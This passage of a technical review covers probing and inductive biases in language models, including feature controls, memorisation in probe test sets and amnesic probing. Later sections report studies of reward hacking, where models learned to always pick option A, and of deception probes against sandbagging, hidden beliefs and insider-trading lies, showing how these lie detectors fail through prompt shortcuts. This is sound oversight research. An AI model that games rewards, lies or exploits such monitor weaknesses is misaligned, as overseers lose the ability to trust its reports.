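On the ambiguous tasks, by contrast, the 12 smaller-data models followed the surface features overall without inoculation. Only RoBERTa-base showed a somewhat consistent linguistic preference, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

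Inoculation revealed differences among the others:

| Words of pretraining | Inoculating examples (of about 10,000) at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was incomplete even with 100 |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already in the middle of the switch with none |

Models relied most on title case, and less on word order and the presence of "the". They had little preference for sentence length, and most followed the linguistic feature instead, even without inoculation. The models did well on the length control, so an inability to measure length doesn't explain this.

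On tasks involving "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature, even though the presence of "the" also predicted every training label. None of the other models did this without inoculation. When the choice was between irregular verbs and title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 inoculating examples to use the linguistic rule, and the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped using the title-case rule but never used the linguistic one.

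### The gap between the two curves

The main result is that control scores rise with much less pretraining than bias scores need to shift toward linguistic features. Control scores for main verbs and irregular verbs are already near their ceiling at 1 million words, and scores for the other two linguistic features get there by 100 million. Bias scores begin to favor linguistic features only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. For main verbs, then, a model needs at least a thousand times more text to prefer the feature than to represent it. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds a linguistic preference mostly by teaching the model which features matter, rather than how to extract them.

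The controls show that models with little pretraining do represent most of these features. Without the controls, only the bias curve would be visible, and it would suggest that these models hadn't learned enough grammar. The apparent remedy would then be to teach them to find the main verb, when a model that can already find it but relies on "the" may need only some counterexamples. The inoculation results support this, because a hundred sentences were enough to switch the models pretrained on 10 million words, and so few sentences are unlikely to have taught them English verb grammar from scratch.

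The evidence for the gap has a weakness, however, because a control near its ceiling can't show further improvement. The linguistic features may have kept getting easier to extract between 1 million and 30 billion words, and that might explain the growing preference. If so, models would not learn "which features matter" separately from how to extract them. Measuring how many examples each control takes to learn, an approach similar to Voita and Titov's description length, would help distinguish these explanations.

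The controls show that a model pretrained on 1 million words can learn the main-verb feature from fine-tuning. They don't show how much that pretraining contributed, because the study's 13 models also don't include an untrained RoBERTa.

### Later models on the same test

Other researchers have since used the set on models of about the same size. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, report an average bias score of −0.10 for BERT. With 3.3 billion words of pretraining, BERT falls between the 1-billion-word models and RoBERTa-base, as the 2020 results would predict. Their own models, pretrained on about 400 million words of Wikipedia, scored lower:

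| Model | Weights (millions) | Prefers the grammatical sentence (%) | Linguistic bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 | 85.6 | −0.10 |
| Base | 98 | 82.9 | −0.47 |
| Small | 28 | 78.6 | −0.56 |
| Extra small | 9 | 73.4 | −0.55 |

The third column comes from BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The base model scores only 2.7 points below BERT on BLiMP but far below it on preference, which again shows a gap between representing grammar and using it. But BLiMP covers many other constructions, so it can't replace a control on the particular features being compared.

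The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on 10 million or 100 million words, closer to the amount of language a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that bias scores in the first edition were largely negative, but that ELC-BERT and Contextualizer did much better. ELC-BERT gives each layer a weighted combination of all earlier layers, and Contextualizer changed how the training text was presented. Bazin and colleagues describe ELC-BERT's linguistic preference as weak and note that the winning entry trained on 10 million words still followed surface features.

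These exceptions qualify the 2020 result. RoBERTa needed billions of words to develop a linguistic preference, but a different architecture developed a weak one with 100 million.

Bazin and colleagues also warn that the set is not really a test of syntax, because a bias score does not show whether a model has learned a particular construction. They are right about the bias score, but the set's feature controls address that question, so a study that makes any claim about a model's knowledge has to publish them too.

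### Testing preference by prompting

Current language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 on sets of examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. GPT-3 strongly favored sentiment over superficial features such as punctuation. Adding an instruction or replacing the labels with meaningful words could shift its preference, but strong preferences were difficult to overcome.

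Prompting also avoids the objection that fine-tuning taught the model the feature, because the control and the ambiguous test use the same weights.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, give a particularly simple example with Llama 3.1 8B. The model sees lists of two numbers, each followed by one number from the list, and has to continue the pattern:

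| Prompt | Examples | Rules that fit | Picks the even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 | Even number | 94% |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 | Even number or first number | 0% |

The lists to be completed were the same in both conditions, and the control shows that the model can find and apply the even-number rule. The 0% therefore reflects a preference for a rival rule, presumably "take the first number". (The paper's sample ambiguous prompt ends with [6, 1], for which both rules give 6, but a score of 0% implies that the even number came second in the test lists.)

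Something similar happens with more natural examples. Given "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. North Korea is both the Hwasong-6 missile's producer and its country, so the prompt fits two tasks.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the competing tasks inside the model. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text, and found some whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. Ambiguous prompts activated fewer of the heads for the intended task and activated those for the competing task more strongly. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the 94% and 0%, because some of the labels are imprecise. The heads for the even-number rule, for example, produced words such as "pair" and "two", which could equally describe a list of two numbers.

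In a related design, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares ambiguous examples with "identifying" ones that fit only the intended task. The prompts had 2, 4 or 8 examples and the same test questions in both conditions. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights were more accurate with identifying examples, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. Adding ambiguous examples is evidently a poor substitute for adding identifying ones.

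Researchers can also use a probe to check whether a model represents the rule it doesn't follow. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models several examples of an arithmetic operation, one of them corrupted so that it pointed to a different operation. Linear probes found both the correct and the misleading rule in the intermediate layers, so the models represented the correct rule in some form even though the corrupted example could make them answer wrongly. A behavioural control is a stricter test, because the model has to be able to act on the rule.

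### Ambiguous training in current models

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used ambiguous fine-tuning to study what motivates a model's choices. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which favors qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost.

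The experiment on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, had these steps:

- The researchers continued the model's pretraining on documents about dispatchers. One copy received documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another about dispatchers who maximise profit.
- They fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.
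- They tested both on assignments where the two choices differed.

The copy with the charter documents followed the charter in 90% of the tests, and the copy with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 92%. Both copies were fine-tuned on the same examples, which fit either behavior, so the difference must have come from the documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter in only 13% of the tests, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 46%. The replacements inoculated the copies against preferences that the researchers had trained into them, and this took about as few examples as in the 2020 study.

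Baines and colleagues also ran a counterpart to the feature control, in which every fine-tuning example unambiguously favored the charter. The models then followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so they could apply them. But models that had never seen the charter documents did equally well. The fine-tuning was therefore enough to teach the rules, and passing this control did not show that the documents had taught them.

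Two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples are a better check. GLM-4.5-Air followed them in 53% of cases with the documents and 19% without them. The model could therefore use rules it got only from the documents, though much less reliably than rules shown in the examples.

In conversation, the model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that had not switched, so it had kept the information but stopped acting on it. However, most conditions had only one training run, and reciting a rule is easier than applying it to a list of crews.

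The training signal can be ambiguous in reinforcement learning too, where a model is rewarded for good answers instead of being shown them. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes multiple-choice training in which the correct answer was always option A. The rewarded answers were all correct, but a model could earn the same reward by always choosing A as by working out the answer. The models learned to favor option A, and they still favored it on data they had not trained on.

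Training models from scratch on ambiguous data limits what a control can show. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), small models had to learn an abstract rule about the roles of symbols. In some training sets, each symbol always had the same role, so a model could memorise the pairings instead. The test then reversed these pairings, and models trained with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed it. Models with larger vocabularies passed in every condition, probably because memorising many pairings is harder. In the control, the symbols gave no clue to the role, and models with the 100-symbol vocabulary learned the rule. This shows that this kind of model can learn it, but not that the failing models represented it, because the two groups shared no pretraining.

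Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, asked whether evidence for a rule in one language can settle an ambiguity in another. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", and not with the nearest noun, "donkey". The researchers trained small models on one language and then on English text from which they had removed sentences that distinguish these two rules. They compared models whose first language had contained such sentences with models whose first language had not:

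| First language | Accuracy without the evidence (%) | Accuracy with the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Guessing gives 50%. The evidence seems to help slightly, and the researchers found that transfer failed when the two training texts shared no vocabulary, even if both were English. A model that consistently matched verbs to the nearest noun would score far below 50% on sentences where that noun and the subject differ in number. Scores just above 50% suggest that most of these models didn't reliably match verbs to either the subject or the nearest noun. If so, the small gains may reflect how well the models had learned agreement more than which rule they preferred.

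## Keeping test material apart from training material

Fine-tuning on a feature control gives the classifier thousands of labelled sentences, and it may be able to label similar test sentences using only what it memorized from them. Researchers therefore need to choose test sentences based on what the classifier could have memorized.

### What a classifier can memorise

| What the classifier remembers | Why this works on a test sentence | Test material that defeats it |
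|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | The same sentence was in the training data | New sentences |
| Templates | Training sentences with this pattern always had the label 1 | New sentence patterns |
| Key words | Training sentences with "slept" always had the label 1 | New words |

Removing duplicates and then splitting a dataset at random rules out only memorization of whole sentences. This limitation matters most when a program generates the data, because it makes thousands of sentences from a few templates, so nearly every test sentence closely resembles sentences in the training data.

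In a small dataset, a random split can push a probe's score below chance (50%) because the probe has memorised words. Suppose ten statements mention Egypt, five true and five false. If all five true ones and two of the false ones end up in the training data, the probe may learn that "Egypt" goes with truth and then label the three remaining false statements as true.

Warstadt and colleagues used different sentence templates and different words for training and testing. For the main-verb feature, the training sentences put the competing verb in a clause that follows a verb ("hated that..."), and the test sentences put it in a clause that follows a noun ("these reports that..."). For the feature "has *the* before *a*", sentences generally had four places for an article or similar word. This allows six arrangements with "the" first, and the researchers divided them between training and test.

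They also divided the word lists for irregular verbs, adjectives, and predicates such as "eager" and "likely". The test words should be new to the classifier but not to the pretrained model, which could hardly represent anything about a verb missing from its training data. The researchers therefore made sure that every word stem in their vocabulary occurred in the text they used to pretrain their models.

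### An example with irregular verbs

Suppose the training data for the irregular-verb control contains 20 irregular past-tense verbs, such as "slept", and 20 regular verbs in the present tense, such as "meow". The test data contains 20 new verbs of each kind, with 50 sentences per verb, so there are 1,000 test sentences for each label.

One classifier has memorised the 20 irregular verbs. It labels every sentence with a familiar verb correctly, but it has to guess on the new ones and gets about half of each kind right. Its Matthews correlation is then

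(500 × 500 − 500 × 500) / 1,000² = 0.

If it instead gives every sentence with an unfamiliar verb the label 0, the formula becomes 0/0, which researchers conventionally count as 0.

Another classifier relies on something that irregular past-tense verbs have in common in the model's activations. If it gets 980 of each 1,000 sentences right, its score is

(980 × 980 − 20 × 20) / 1,000² = 0.96.

On new sentences with the old verbs, both classifiers would have scored close to 1.

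The 2,000 test sentences provide less evidence than they seem to, because a classifier that guesses will probably give a verb the same label in all 50 of its sentences. Its score therefore depends on about 40 guesses. Such scores typically vary by about 0.16 around zero, so an occasional 0.3 would not be surprising. Reducing this variation requires more verbs, since adding sentences with the same verbs doesn't help.

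### Memorisation in probing test sets

The same problem affects probes on frozen models. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases using only the model's activations for them, as in Tenney and colleagues' probe for who did what to whom. Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted a test item as memorisable if it also occurred in the training data and always had the same label there. In the large OntoNotes dataset for part-of-speech tagging, 98% of the test items were memorisable.

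The researchers then removed the memorisable items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. These are the results for a linear probe, with the scores on all items worked out from the relative drops that the paper reports:

| Task and dataset | Memorisable items (%) | All items: BERT / random copy (%) | Other items only: BERT / random copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98 | 96.5 / 62.1 | 81.6 / 17.4 |
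| Type of name (CoNLL-2003) | 87 | 96.8 / 82.8 | 88.0 / 54.3 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (English Web Treebank) | 42 | 69.7 / 66.4 | 66.5 / 62.7 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3 | 56.2 / 22.6 | 55.1 / 22.4 |

On the names, the gap between BERT and its random copy grew from 14 points to 34. Memorisation had hidden much of the difference, because a probe can learn which label goes with each name even from random activations. The random copy lost a larger share of its accuracy than BERT did on 11 of the 17 datasets.

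Leaving out repeated items did not clearly separate the two models on the other tasks. For grammatical links, the random copy stayed within 4 points of BERT even on the remaining items, so exact repetition cannot explain why the two models score alike there. A probe with a hidden layer separated them somewhat better, at 79.3% and 72.7%.

The remaining items are words that the probe has never seen or has seen with several labels, so they are not a typical sample of the language. Accuracy with BERT is also lower on these items, so the 81.6% does not estimate how well BERT represents parts of speech in general. The comparison with the random copy is still fair because both are tested on the same items. This method also needs a large dataset, since removing 98% of the 212,121 OntoNotes test items leaves only about 4,000.

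Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length, Voita and Titov's alternative to accuracy, may be unnecessary on large datasets. Their results support this if the aim is only to tell trained models from random ones. But description length also measures how easily a probe can learn the labels, and removing test items does not provide that measurement.

### What a pass does not exclude

A classifier can pass on new patterns and new words by relying on a feature other than the intended one, if that feature predicts the label in both training and test. In the irregular-verb control, sentences with label 1 contain an irregular verb in the past tense, and those with label 0 contain a regular verb in the present. A model that can tell past from present, but not irregular from regular, would pass. Warstadt and colleagues chose the plural present ("the cats meow") because it has no ending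 or auxiliary, such as "-s" or "have", that would give the label away, but this choice lets tense predict the label instead. This weakens their argument only slightly, because tense is also a linguistic feature, but it means that a pass is not specific evidence that the model represents irregularity.

Researchers can use the split to break a known correlation. An adjective after "was" is always a single lowercase word, as in "Lincoln was tall", and a classifier could learn that pattern. The test sentences for this control therefore also include single nouns in the same position, as in "Lincoln was president".

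Fine-tuning may also have taught the classifier a rule that works on the test sentences. None of the 13 models is untrained, so this is hard to rule out, but there is some indirect evidence against it. The least pretrained models scored low on adjectives and control constructions, which suggests that the fine-tuning data was not enough by itself for those features. The word lists give the irregular-verb control some protection, because an untrained model would not connect "ran" with "slept" before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on "slept" would teach it little about "ran".

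The main-verb control lacks this protection because its training and test material is only partly separated, with the same "-ing" verbs appearing in both. The classifier can't determine the label just by recognising these verbs, since sentences with either label can contain one. It still has to work out which verb is the main one, but it doesn't have to recognise the ending on an unfamiliar verb. Models pretrained on only 1 million words already do well on this control, so an untrained baseline would have been most useful here.

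*Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe with a more serious flaw in its train-test split. The researchers trained the probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about another, such as science. It separated lies from honest answers perfectly for every pair of subjects. However, the lies on every subject were produced with the same template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template.

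### Why a failure does not prove absence

A classifier may fail simply because the test patterns are unfamiliar. In the ambiguous tasks, the auxiliary test data (ambiguous sentences in new patterns) can show whether this is happening. A feature control has no equivalent data because it has only one rule. Testing new words in old patterns and old words in new patterns would show which change caused a drop in performance, but the irregular-verb control changes both at once.

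Fine-tuning can also damage what the model represented beforehand. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, cite a 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and lower scores on unfamiliar data. Their own main experiment used small models and an artificial task:

- They pretrained 278 models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never received any coordinates and had to work out the map from these statements.
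- They fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In every training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.
- They tested the models on questions that mixed cities from the two regions.

The models differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and the median model correctly answered 89% of new questions of the kind it was trained on. But accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

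Models that did worse on the mixed questions tended to have larger weight changes during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40). When Yang and Park penalised changes to the activations, many of these models could no longer learn even the ordinary questions. Without the penalty, they had evidently fitted the training data by changing their activations.

This doesn't show that fine-tuning destroyed a good map, because the weaker models may never have had one. A more direct test used Pythia-160M, a real language model. The researchers taught it facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of those facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 22.2% on people it had not practised such questions about. Penalising changes to the model's activations raised the score to between 24.4% and 29.1%, depending on the layer. Some of the failure therefore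 came from the fine-tuning, although the gain was small and this was the weakest of ten versions of the model. On the larger Pythia-410M, the penalty helped in 12 of 18 settings.

Random seeds are another reason not to rely on one failure. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their city models 14 times each. Only models near the boundary between success and failure varied much, so most of the overall spread came from pretraining. The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT described earlier had identical pretraining, so their spread came from fine-tuning alone. McCoy and colleagues report that pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of ordinary examples, but accuracy on one category of the out-of-domain test ranged from 4% to 76% across copies.

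BERT's training data also favored a rival rule. Feature controls have no rival rule, so they may vary less, but we can't assume they are stable. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by Weber and colleagues (2018) in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on ordinary test items, but their scores on one harder test ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

Warstadt and colleagues ran each control once for every combination of model and learning rate, so a single low score could come from a bad run. Low scores from all three models at the same amount of pretraining are better evidence that something is missing.

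### Probes for truthfulness and deception

Researchers hope to use probes to detect when a language model is lying. They usually have to train these probes on lies they asked a model to tell, then apply them to lies told for other reasons, so each use is something like an out-of-domain test.

Early results were fairly encouraging, though the standard was lenient. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 blog post, describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on the others. Of the probes on the middle and later layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. If a direct probe scores 90% on a yes-or-no dataset, a probe trained on another dataset passes with any score above 72%, and guessing gives 50%.

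Probes can also transfer well between sets of simple statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on statements about medical treatments reached an average Matthews correlation of 0.82 on statements about where cities are.

Harder tests have given worse results:

- Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and ethics. They tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a task that told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.
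- Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception. They tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.
- Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared prompted lies with those of 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of yes and no answers.

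| Study | Measure (chance is 0.5) | Same kind of data | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | AUROC | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| Yoo and Skapars | AUROC | Not given for role-play | 0.87 and 0.71 (insider trading), 0.61 (sandbagging) |
| Cooney and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code for a probe published in 2025 set its threshold. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When they corrected the error, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

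Access to activations doesn't always help a lie detector transfer to new types of lies. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie detectors on Llama and Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies, but on one new type, detectors that used only the reply and its word probabilities did better than those that also used activations.

These failures don't mean that the models lack the information, because new probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on the three test datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. They also trained a better probe on the role-play data by restricting it to a small set of the activations' principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They searched for a set that made the probe work well on the other datasets, and with about 15 components it reached 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset. The search used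 labels from the test datasets, so this score isn't a fair measure of transfer, but it shows that a suitable direction existed and ordinary training didn't find it.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has one general direction for truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between sets of factual questions but mostly failed elsewhere, such as on mathematics. Training a probe on six of the datasets did not make it transfer reliably to the seventh. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, trained one probe on all their domains together and found that it did well on each. They take this as evidence for a general direction.

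The two results are compatible, because Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on. The probe may have combined several narrower directions, a possibility they mention. Leaving a domain out of training is the stricter test of generality, because a joint probe's accuracy on domains included in its training cannot show that it will detect a kind of lie missing from that training.

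Further training seems to rearrange these features as well. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary truths and tested them on sycophantic lies, in models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The AUROC fell from 0.74 for both sizes of Llama to 0.62 and 0.59. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, even if both versions represent the feature.

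Successful transfer can be misleading too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B while the model played characters such as a flat-earther. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the honest answers always followed the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the false ones followed a prompt describing the character, so a probe could separate them by the prompt alone. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33.

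One test of what the probes were tracking used questions for which the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the false answers as more truthful. The exception had given inverted results elsewhere. Many training sets for lie detectors include instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the probes had apparently learned to detect something closer to instruction-following than to truth.

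von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included true answers given against instructions. It scored 0.98 on the characters with either arrangement of prompts. It also scored 1.0 on the formatting test, which is weaker evidence because they had designed its training data to remove that shortcut. Passing tests for known shortcuts does not rule out unknown ones: on Gemma 4, an older probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt.

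## Removing a feature from the model to test whether it is used

To find out whether a model uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers can remove the feature from the activations at one layer, run the later layers on what remains, and measure how much worse the model does at its own task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method under that name and applied it to BERT.

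"Amnesic Probing" removed grammatical features from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before the removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% when it could see the word it had to predict and about 57% when the word was hidden, as in pretraining. The figures below are for visible words unless stated otherwise.

### Projecting out a direction

The weights of a linear probe for a true-or-false feature define a direction in the space of activations. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, projecting it out of an activation h gives

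h′ = h − (h · w)w,

where h · w measures how far h extends along w. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per word, and nouns differed from verbs along w = (0.8, 0.6):

| Word | h | h · w | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge (singular noun) | (5, 0) | 4 | (1.8, −2.4) |
| judges (plural noun) | (2, 4) | 4 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| follows (singular verb) | (−3, −6) | −6 | (1.8, −2.4) |
| follow (plural verb) | (−6, −2) | −6 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

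After the projection, "judge" and "follows" have the same activation, so later layers can't distinguish the noun from the verb, though they can still distinguish singular from plural.

Removing one direction rarely removes a feature completely. *Refit the Probe* gives the example of a label y that appears in both coordinates of a representation, h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first coordinate, projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's performance after the projection therefore doesn't show whether it needs the feature. The model fails if its later layers read the first coordinate, even though the information is still there, and is unaffected if they read the second, even though it may depend on the feature.

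Real models behave similarly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes removing directions that indicate a text's language. At selected layers of three models, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every setting tested. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), removing the direction that marked memorised texts from one layer of a small Pythia model weakened the signal there by three quarters. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, and the model still recited the texts. Training a new probe after the removal takes little compute and helps show whether the feature is really gone.

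### Three ways to remove more

Elazar and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the feature, projects out the directions the classifier relies on, and trains another classifier on what is left. They repeated this until the classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Each round can remove one direction per label, so INLP can quickly remove several hundred directions for a feature with 41 labels.

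For each label, *mean projection* finds a direction by subtracting the average activation of all other words from the average activation of the words with that label. A single projection then removes all these directions. In the example with two copies of y, the averages for y = 1 and y = 0 are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The direction between them is the diagonal, and projecting it out removes both copies.

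*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if all labels have the same average activation, even if the activations differ in other ways. This holds for the usual (convex) measures of loss, because the classifier's loss on real activations is at least as high as it would be if every word had the average activation for its label. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the feature after any of these methods.

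### The two controls

Removing hundreds of directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions lowers performance as much as removing the feature's directions, the drop is not evidence that the model used the feature.

Removing a feature may also remove information that merely correlates with it, as a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. To check, the researchers attached 32 numbers identifying the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the prediction layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, losing the label can account for the drop. This control is less strict than the random one, because the labels may compensate for other lost information and because retraining may help without them. Retraining the layer on the edited activations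 alone would separate the effect of retraining from that of the labels.

The original results for word prediction were:

| Feature removed | Directions | Accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With labels returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical relation, such as subject) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
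| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe detected the start of a phrase in BERT's last layer with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. The last layer thus represents phrase boundaries, but the step that turns its activations into a word doesn't seem to use them, though earlier layers may. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries from earlier layers reduced accuracy most at layers 5 to 7. A result from amnesic probing only applies to the part of the model after the removal.

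The dependency result is less convincing. Random removal did nearly as much damage, and returning the labels restored accuracy only to 74%.

### The 2025 replication

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the features with all three removal methods. BERT again started at 94.12%.

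| Feature | Method | Directions | Accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
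| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With INLP, removing dependency labels eliminated nearly all of BERT's accuracy, but removing random directions lowered it even more, so the drop doesn't show whether BERT uses the labels. With mean projection, removing the labels lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 0.14. This difference is evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, or something closely tied to them, to predict words.

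The random control for INLP also removed more information than INLP did, even though both removed the same number of directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions cover the whole space, and removing them leaves nothing for the prediction layer to use. INLP's directions overlap, so in the hidden-word version, 738 of them removed only 425 independent dimensions.

This also helps explain why the result for the 45 parts of speech changed. INLP removed 585 directions in the original study and 765 in the replication, because random factors in training affect how many rounds it needs. Accuracy after random removal was 56% in the original study but 5% in the replication, and the apparent evidence of use disappeared. That evidence reappears when mean projection or LEACE is used instead of INLP.

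For mean projection, the random control has the opposite weakness because it changes the activations too little. Directions between label averages tend to carry more of the activations' variation than random directions do. In the hidden-word version, the edited activations had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.81 after mean projection for dependency labels, but 0.97 after random removal, where 1 means an activation's direction is unchanged. Some of the 15-point drop may therefore come from general damage to the activations.

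After either mean projection or LEACE, a new probe identified dependency labels with only 14.33% accuracy, down from about 75% and close to the 11.44% from always guessing the most common label. The two methods removed the feature about equally well by this measure, but BERT lost only 7 points with LEACE, so about half of the loss from mean projection probably came from removing other information.

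The results of restoring the correct labels after removal support the ranking of the methods. For dependency labels, restoring them raised accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP. The conclusions about mean projection and LEACE also hold for hidden words. Removing the 45 parts of speech by mean projection lowered accuracy from 57% to 34%, while random removal barely changed it. The published figures come from single runs, but most of these gaps are large.

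An average drop in accuracy can hide which predictions depend on the feature. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from BERT's representations of masked words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a". Knowing that a masked word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

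### Stricter controls in later work

*Refit the Probe* compares removals at a fixed number of directions and trains a new probe after each one. In small models trained on two of its sequence-tracking tasks, one of them the odd-or-even task, removing a single probe direction lowered the model's accuracy by at most 4.9%. The models still appeared to use the information, since removing it with INLP eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%.

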